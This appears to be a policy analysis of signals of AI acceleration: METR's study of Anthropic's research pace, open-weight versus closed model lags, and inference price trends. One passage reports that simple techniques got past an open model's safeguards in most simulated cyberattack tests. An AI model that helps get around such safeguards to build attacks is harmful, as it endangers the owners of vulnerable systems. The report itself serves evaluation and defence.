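Steady growth in computing power can't explain a change of pace, so compute could have caused the acceleration only if Anthropic had started increasing its training compute faster than before. METR looked at compute figures for many areas of training and is confident that this was not the cause. The finding matters because even if AI were generally advancing slowly, a company could easily produce a burst of progress by spending investors' money on more compute. Compute may still contribute to progress without accounting for the extra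 speed.

The remaining possible causes of the acceleration are people, ideas and AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI's help. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff could not agree on a figure.

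Staff told METR that people still lead the research with AI's help, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

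### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of how much AI increases their own productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model in October rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

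Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress. The answers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

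Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, Anthropic could be progressing only twice as fast. Suppose that 55 percent of the time needed to produce a better model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other 45 percent goes on waiting for training runs and on other steps that AI doesn't shorten. The total falls to:

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 = 0.496

The company then finishes in about half the time. If AI made the first part instant, the company would still be only 2.2 times as fast as before. The polls also include work that people would not have done without AI. A researcher who runs twelve experiments in the time one used to take makes less than twelve times the progress if the extra eleven are less valuable.

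In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar objection to an earlier fourfold claim. Its rough guess was that AI sped up staff work by about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. That is hard to reconcile with METR's result unless much changed by October. Progress depends on compute as well as labour, so AI would normally have to more than double effective labour to double the pace of progress.

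### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

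McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup in detail would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster. A frontier-first government would have some sympathy with this argument, since it also wants to keep such methods from rivals. It could reasonably ask to read the full report in confidence.

Reading the hidden evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to fit it together. For example, METR saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This bears on the dispute over whether a shortage of chips will hold back automated researchers. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks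 several times as it received more detail, it isn't confident in its current view, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Compute might also become scarce only later, when many more AI researchers need it for experiments.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will assess and manage the dangers of more capable models. Redwood Research describes a doubling as the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold for risks from automated research.

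On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its own measurements. The company also judged the model far from able to substitute for its scientists and engineers. Six weeks later Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of the study and the company's policy.

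The disagreement is partly about what counts as "AI-attributable". If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, or 1.72 times using the index figure of 1.9. At that 80 percent share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled it. METR's central estimates therefore put Anthropic at the threshold if all causes count and somewhat below it if only AI counts, while the upper end of METR's range puts Anthropic above it either way. Deciding whether the faster pace is "sustained" also requires a judgment about how long it has to last.

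A government that sets its own trigger at a doubling would have the same problem. Because 2 lies well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a year of data of this quality cannot show whether a company is above or below the trigger. The government would at least need to specify beforehand which index it will use, how the index treats difficulty, and whether progress from hiring counts. Otherwise the company could choose among several defensible answers after seeing the results.

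Anthropic also wrote in the card that external testing had produced findings consistent with its determination. METR did some of that testing, asking whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten business days and stressed that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Ten days with one model is too short to measure well how a company's pace changed over a year. METR's longer study could measure that change, but it was only half finished at the time.

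### What outsiders knew, and when

Anthropic had addressed the same question in its August risk report, which has public and private versions. In the public version, it acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

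The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but readers could easily have thought it meant the company was well short of a doubling. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

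| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just under 2 times, possibly more |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| Before 5 November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
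| 5 November | METR's study | About 2 times overall, 1.9 times on the index |

About three months passed between the private estimate and the public one. At twice the old pace, three months brings as much progress as six months did before. The lag for individual models was similar. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models in the study, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Outsiders learned of their results between a few weeks and four months after training ended.

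The first independent estimate came 13 months after October 2025, when the pace appears to have changed. Anthropic needed about ten months of results before it wrote down a figure close to 2, and some of its staff still doubt how to interpret the data. Better disclosure could have saved the public only about three months, because the rest of the delay was the time needed to distinguish a new trend from noise.

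The public found out this early because Anthropic invited METR in. McCandlish says the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so similar changes at other developers could take much longer to become public. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish a report "in the coming weeks" analyzing its pace and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

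### What the released models showed

A government that watched only public models would have seen much less. The best score on Epoch AI's public index has climbed at a fairly steady pace since 2024. That index tracks the best model from any company, so an acceleration at Anthropic alone might not affect it. Anthropic's releases were also ambiguous. In the spring, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had followed Opus 4.5 in less than three months, and Mythos had come two months later. He thought an acceleration led by Anthropic might be starting but that it was too early to tell.

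thezvi writes that even in November, the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. They also account for the difference between the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and METR's 1.9.

An invented example shows why the newest models matter so much. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year on an index. In one case, it jumps 4.5 points once and then goes back to gaining 10 a year. In the other, its rate rises to 19 points a year and stays there.

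| Months since the change | Total gain after a one-time jump | Total gain at the faster rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 14.3 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 14.5 | 19 | 4.5 |

After six months, nobody can distinguish the two cases. After a year, the company sees a difference of 4.5 points. An outsider who gets each model's results three months late sees only 2.3 points, which might be within the index's margin of error. A short delay in disclosure can therefore hide much of the evidence for a recent change of pace.

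METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by dating each one to the day most Anthropic employees first had access to it. A government could ask developers to report each model's scores on that date instead of at release. This would reveal less about methods than the records Anthropic redacted, and it would remove much of the three-month lag.

### The share of research that AI does

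In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolates from this series and expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that research to be plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

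Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. A newer model could rate AI as the leader more often than an older one did, which would raise the index without any change in the work. Six months is also a short period to extrapolate from, particularly if the first tasks Claude took over were the easiest to delegate.

The index is compatible with METR's estimate. If Claude did 26 percent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the speed, AI would also have to make the remaining 74 percent go about one and a half times as fast by assisting people. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that most of the benefit comes from assistance. The share of research Claude leads does not measure that benefit.

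The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, put Claude's share of the company's merged code (code accepted into its working software) at over 80 percent in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. If research consisted only of writing code, automating 80 percent of it would make research five times as fast. Because this share cannot exceed 100 percent, it will soon stop changing even if research keeps speeding up.

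OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a share. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A milestone is easy to understand, but after a company declares that it has reached one, the milestone can't be used to track whether progress is speeding up.

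OpenAI's more detailed figures are less impressive than the title "intern" suggests. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because the definition of an intern covers only well-defined tasks, and much of a researcher's work is not well defined.

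### Evidence from real research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol was used on one of the papers. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the study, published four months before METR's report, used models older than the ones behind Anthropic's latest gains. Still, its findings are consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI does much of the implementation and people still decide what is worth trying and whether a result is any good.

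After METR's report, Naam published a critique arguing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. His critique is a more serious challenge than the case studies because it draws on newer data. But he uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence mostly concerns how long a task AI can do reliably, while METR's concerns how fast one company's models are improving. AI could fail at most long research tasks and still double the pace of improvement if it made the short tasks around them much quicker. The two sets of evidence would conflict if success on real research tasks at Anthropic had barely improved during the year in which its index score grew twice as fast, but only Anthropic has the records to check this.

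Kinniment and colleagues, whose later tests covered only public models, found that models improved rapidly but remained weak on tasks that need judgment, which fits either account.

### A doubled pace in a slow world

In a fast world, the multiplier on the pace of research should keep growing, from 2 to 3 and beyond, as each generation of models takes over more of the work. A single doubling is not enough to show this, because AI assistance could raise the pace once, as other good tools have done, after which progress would continue at the new rate or slow down as ideas became harder to find. METR sees a significant risk that the multiplier will keep growing but has not yet measured such growth. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, it would also struggle to detect a rise from 2 to 2.5.

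How far the report should move a government depends heavily on evidence the government can't see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finding like METR's has an 80 percent chance of appearing in a fast world and a 30 percent chance in a slow one. A government that started with a 30 percent estimate for the fast world would raise it to 53 percent, just enough to switch to a frontier-first strategy if the two possible mistakes were equally bad. If the index or the redacted records could easily have misled METR, the chance of such a finding in a slow world might be 45 percent instead. The government's estimate would then rise only to 43 percent, and it would keep its adoption-first strategy. Access to the full report could determine which strategy a government near its threshold chooses.

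## The lag between open-weight and closed models

METR's study covers how fast one leading company is improving its models. A government also needs to know how soon everyone else can match those models, and the most convenient public measure is the lag between open-weight and closed models. Analysts can test open-weight models themselves, so they can date when a capability became available beyond a few companies. Most 2026 estimates of the lag are between two and eight months.

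### Counting the months

An open model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier release of the first closed model to score at least as high. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the ECI. The best closed models had stayed near 150 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. It was also about 6 points behind the leading closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which had reached 157.7 in March.

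Epoch AI repeats a calculation like this for every day in a period, each time using the best open model available, and averages the results. From January to late May 2026, the average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found averages of three months and about 7 points.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the refits. If the open model must have the higher central score, the lag rises to six months. The 8-point gap fits the six-month figure better, since the frontier gains 15 points a year and so takes 6.4 months to gain 8.

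The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a progress index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and counts back from the day an open model's weights come out. On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. If an open developer releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind when it arrives, the lag climbs from two months to six before each new release and averages four.

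### Different lags for the same model

The choice of test affects the measured lag even more. On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and several evaluators compared it with older closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics, and also quotes Z.ai's own claim about coding.

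| Evaluator and test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
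| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Developers can tune a model to public tests by training it on similar questions or adjusting it until the scores rise, but not to held-out tests, whose questions the evaluator keeps private. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and 4 points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Tuning explains only part of the wider gap on PortBench, because GPQA-Diamond has also become too easy to separate strong models.

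Different tests give very different lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Its developer's results put it about two months behind the frontier in April. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5, on a set of tests it had committed to in advance. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

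*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. It also identifies an error that overstates the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro by running the weights on servers it controlled.

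Older estimates disagree just as much. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that on WeirdML, a private test, the same model only matched GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old. Matching a score may also be weak evidence of usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that companies pay Anthropic for.

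It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's estimate for general capabilities rose from three months to four. AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months in July 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of that range. A single figure also leaves out large differences between skills. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, it never achieved the most serious level of attack, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 tasks.

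### Open models and Chinese models

Analysts often treat the open–closed lag and the China–US lag as one number because, for now, the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a China–US lag, since it compares the best public models from each country whether or not their weights are open. Counting only China's open models would give much the same result, because Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on the ECI, below the open Kimi K2.6.

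The open–closed lag and China's lag behind the United States could easily diverge. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights, the open–closed lag would grow while China stayed as close to the United States as before. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the open–closed lag would drop to zero, and Chinese companies could use the model the same day.

American open models are further behind the frontier than Chinese ones. On 3 December the best American one was Amazon Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind, about three months further than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, one reason is that American developers keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear that competitors will distill them.

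### The same lag in fast and slow worlds

The lag is a signpost for the ease of catching up. It has little to do with the pace of progress, because followers can stay four months behind a leader at any speed. The gap in capability does depend on the pace:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years

A four-month lag leaves a gap of 5 points if the frontier gains 15 points a year and 10 points if it gains 30. Naam equates five points with one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, so the leader's models could handle tasks twice as long as the follower's in the first case and four times as long in the second. A government tracking only the lag would miss this change.

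A change in the lag is also hard to interpret. In this table, the follower always starts four months, or 5 points, behind, and both sides have been gaining 15 points a year.

| What happens | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue at 15 points a year | 5 points | 4 months |
| Leader speeds up to 30, and the follower does the same four months later | 10 points | 4 months |
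| Leader speeds up to 30, follower stays at 15 | 20 points | 8 months |
| Leader stays at 15, follower slows to 7.5 | 12.5 points | 10 months |

A government that tracked only the lag would see no difference between the last two rows, although frontier progress has doubled in one and stayed the same in the other. If the leader slowed to 7.5 points a year and the follower continued at 15, the follower would catch up in eight months. A shrinking lag can therefore be a sign that frontier progress has slowed, though newspapers usually credit the follower. Tracking the ECI's rate of growth alongside the lag resolves most of these cases.

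### Models that nobody outside can test

All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer had it earlier. Anthropic, for example, used its unreleased models internally for weeks or months before outsiders learned of their results. If Anthropic's staff had been using Fable 5.1 for two months before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four months behind when its weights came out, twice the public lag. Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Its index leaves out models without enough public test results, such as unreleased ones, and open models tend to do worse on private tests.

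Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, so the lag between public models understates the true lag only if closed developers hold their models back for longer. They plausibly do so with models they consider dangerous. The public lag is still the right measure for a criminal or a small country that can use only public models. A government comparing its own country's best laboratory with a rival's needs to know how capable both laboratories' unreleased models are, but it can realistically find this out only for its own country's laboratory.

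### Why followers stay close

A follower knows that a method works before spending money on it. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering gave large gains, and DeepSeek published a capable open model of the same kind four months later. Followers also learn many of the details from published papers and newly hired researchers.

Followers also seem to need less computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its work on open models, and the data behind its lag estimate include the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August after training with roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times as many, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Some of the saving comes from five months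 of general improvements in training, which leaders can use too. Still, how easily followers can catch up depends on the computing power they need as well as the time, and a lag in months measures only the time.

Distillation probably explains another part. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and, where possible, its written reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. This is cheaper than discovering the same behaviour through trial and error. Developers may distil their own larger models, or other companies' models with permission, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* relays a US official's allegation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model and suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks.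 Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, and no public evidence shows how much of their progress comes from it.

The answer matters for the lag's future. A developer that depends on distillation has to wait until it can query the stronger model, so it would struggle to overtake and would fall behind if access closed. A developer that mostly reproduces published methods would be much harder to slow down. GLM-5.3 is a partial test because it has strong cyber skills of the sort Anthropic first announced in Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. But Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump and was public from April.

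Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes two pressures that could lengthen the lag. Washington has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips. American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation and now hide more of their models' reasoning. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September, but it gives no calculation, so this is closer to a guess than a forecast. If scarce chips mainly make releases less frequent, the average lag will grow even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before.

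Companies can also lengthen the open–closed lag by withholding weights they already have. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but later kept Muse Spark closed. Developers are generally waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and their reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Some licences have also become stricter. Alibaba, for example, limits commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. None of this makes a capability harder to reproduce, so if the lag passed twelve months for these reasons, a government would be wrong to conclude that rivals had lost the ability to catch up.

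### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, lead author of CSET's report on AI that builds AI, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period after a capability first appears at the frontier and before it spreads widely, when defenders can prepare. AISI calls much the same period "preparation time" for cyber defenders who have access to the best closed models. A temporary lead is therefore useful even if every capability eventually spreads, provided defenders use the time to prepare.

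In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it to selected defenders instead of the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this model can also build complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous. But when the US and British governments tested other Chinese open models, they also found that safeguards did little to prevent this kind of work.

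The buffer in this case was less than five months. Whether that is enough depends on how long the defence takes:

time until the capability spreads − time until defenders get access ≥ time to find flaws, repair them and deliver the repairs

If a developer keeps a new capability to itself for two months and an open model matches it five months after it was developed, defenders have three months to use it first. Getting fixes to users is often the slowest part. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after Mozilla had published the fixes but before the updates reached users. Hospitals and power companies replace software far more slowly than browser makers do.

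New capabilities also spread in stages. The largest open models need a rack of expensive chips, which limits who can run them privately. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. A government therefore has a few months before well-funded attackers get a new capability, and perhaps a year before almost anyone can get it.

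A four-month lag could become too short for defenders if frontier progress speeds up. If the frontier gains 30 points a year instead of 15, defenders have to deal with twice as much new capability in each four-month period. Their ability to speed up repairs, possibly with the same AI models, then matters as much as the lag.

### Lags under three months and over twelve

Any trigger based on the lag needs a fixed method, or it will fire by accident. On Raschka's measure, a trigger set to fire when the lag fell below three months would have fired when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind closed models, then switched off within 30 days because nobody had released a better open model. A daily average over six months, using Epoch AI's stricter matching rule and some held-out tests, would be much steadier. It would also respond more slowly, since a new lag would take six months to fully replace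 the old one in the average.

If the average lag were under three months, secrecy would gain a leading state very little time. The state should then put more into cyber and biological defences and into spreading its own systems abroad, as Sullivan and Feldman suggest for worlds where catching up is easy. This evidence would not justify dropping frontier research, because at 30 points a year, a three-month lead is still 7.5 points, which by Naam's conversion means tasks almost three times as long. Cheap security measures would also remain worthwhile, since theft could eliminate that lead.

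An average lag of more than twelve months would strengthen the case for guarding weights and chips, because the lead would last long enough to turn into military or economic strength. If models improve by 15 points a year, a twelve-month lead means the leader's models can do tasks about eight times as long as its rivals' can. At 30 points a year, the tasks would be 64 times as long, if the conversion from points to task length holds that far. Before acting, officials should check whether rivals have slowed down, the leader has sped up, or companies have merely stopped publishing weights, because the leader has gained ground on its rivals only in the first two cases.

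A middle power with a lag under three months can rely on open-weight models for most purposes and spend its money on staff and on chips to run the models. It can also bargain harder with closed suppliers, because the alternative is nearly as good. But its lag depends on which models it is willing to use. In December 2026 a government that would accept Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind the frontier, while one that ruled out Chinese models was six months behind. Either lag may be short enough for ordinary office work. RedMonk judges that closed models became good enough for practical use in November 2025 and open ones between April and July 2026.

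If the lag passes twelve months, open-weight models are still useful for routine adoption, but they no longer insure a country against losing access to the frontier. By then, the government should have a guaranteed supply of closed models or an agreement with other states to develop one. Such agreements take a long time to negotiate, so it should ideally start when the average lag passes six or eight months. Meanwhile, it can keep copies of the best open weights, though these will fall further behind each month if nobody publishes better ones.

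## Falling inference prices

The lag between open-weight and closed models measures how soon others can match a capability. Whether they can afford to use it depends on the inference price, which is what a user pays to run a trained model. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A report that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive may refer to the price per token, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, or the cost of running the newest model on a hard task.

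The price per token and the cost of reaching a given level of performance can move in opposite directions. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The cost of reaching that score fell by about two-thirds, even though each token cost nearly three times as much.

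### Measuring the three prices

The price per token comes from developers' price lists. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the list prices of individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and finds that they fell by only about 7 percent a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier and finds faster falls, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

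To price a fixed level of performance, analysts choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend. In a July note on measuring models, METR (2026) points out that this method gives no finite price for a model that can't reach the score however much is spent. For the third quantity, analysts take the record-holding model at each date and add up the cost of its benchmark run.

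Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 percent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, cost $0.12 and scored 53 percent. Across all the scores Epoch AI tried, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median was 200-fold when Epoch AI used only data since January 2024.

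Those figures exclude reasoning models, which use many more tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI has since acknowledged that this exclusion makes its earlier estimate poor evidence about current costs, and that the estimate is probably also unusually prone to distortion by models tuned to the benchmarks. It now estimates that prices are falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, include reasoning models by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price, which gives the cost of the whole benchmark run. They then fit this equation:

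log(cost of the run) = *u* + *v* × (log-odds of the score) + *w* × time

Here *w* is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost when the score stays the same. Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, was 4.7-fold, but it is based on 13 price observations, and its 90 percent interval includes a rise in cost. These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Within GPQA, costs fell 31-fold a year in the top band of scores and 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

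Zhu estimates how price varies with capability across the whole market, instead of following the cheapest model, and finds a much slower decline. The price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. Half the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no decline from January to July 2026.

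| Quantity | Source | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price per token of existing models | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 7% |
| Price per token at constant capability, whole market | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 40% |
| Price per token at a fixed score, cheapest model | Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | Down 50-fold (median) |
| Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Down 5- to 10-fold |
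| Cost of a benchmark run by the record holder | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Up 3- to 18-fold |

A government buying AI would most like to know the price per completed task. Zhu published an estimate of it in August 2026 and withdrew it in November. The revised paper has three versions of a price index, with different starting months and estimation windows. The price rises 36 percent a year in the version that starts in April 2025, more than doubles in the one from September 2025, and falls 38 percent in the one from March 2026. All three estimates are too uncertain to show whether the price rose or fell. The main problem is that each model's token use was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply that measurement to every earlier month. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, that the cost of reaching a given level of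 performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but could not test it with these data.

### A $10 task and a $30 task

A fixed level of performance can get cheaper while the best available performance gets more expensive. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but setting a new record takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. The table gives an invented case in which the cost of a given task falls 10-fold each year while the cost at the frontier rises 3-fold. Both rates are within the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues found.

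| | Last year | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's hardest task | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| This year's hardest task | Not possible | $30 | $3 |
| Next year's hardest task | Not possible | Not possible | $90 |

Last year, a ministry with $1 million could have paid for 100,000 of the hardest tasks of the time. This year it can pay for a million of those same tasks, or about 33,000 of the new hardest ones. The new tasks will also become affordable with time. After four months, roughly the average lag of open-weight models, their price would fall from $30 each to about $14.

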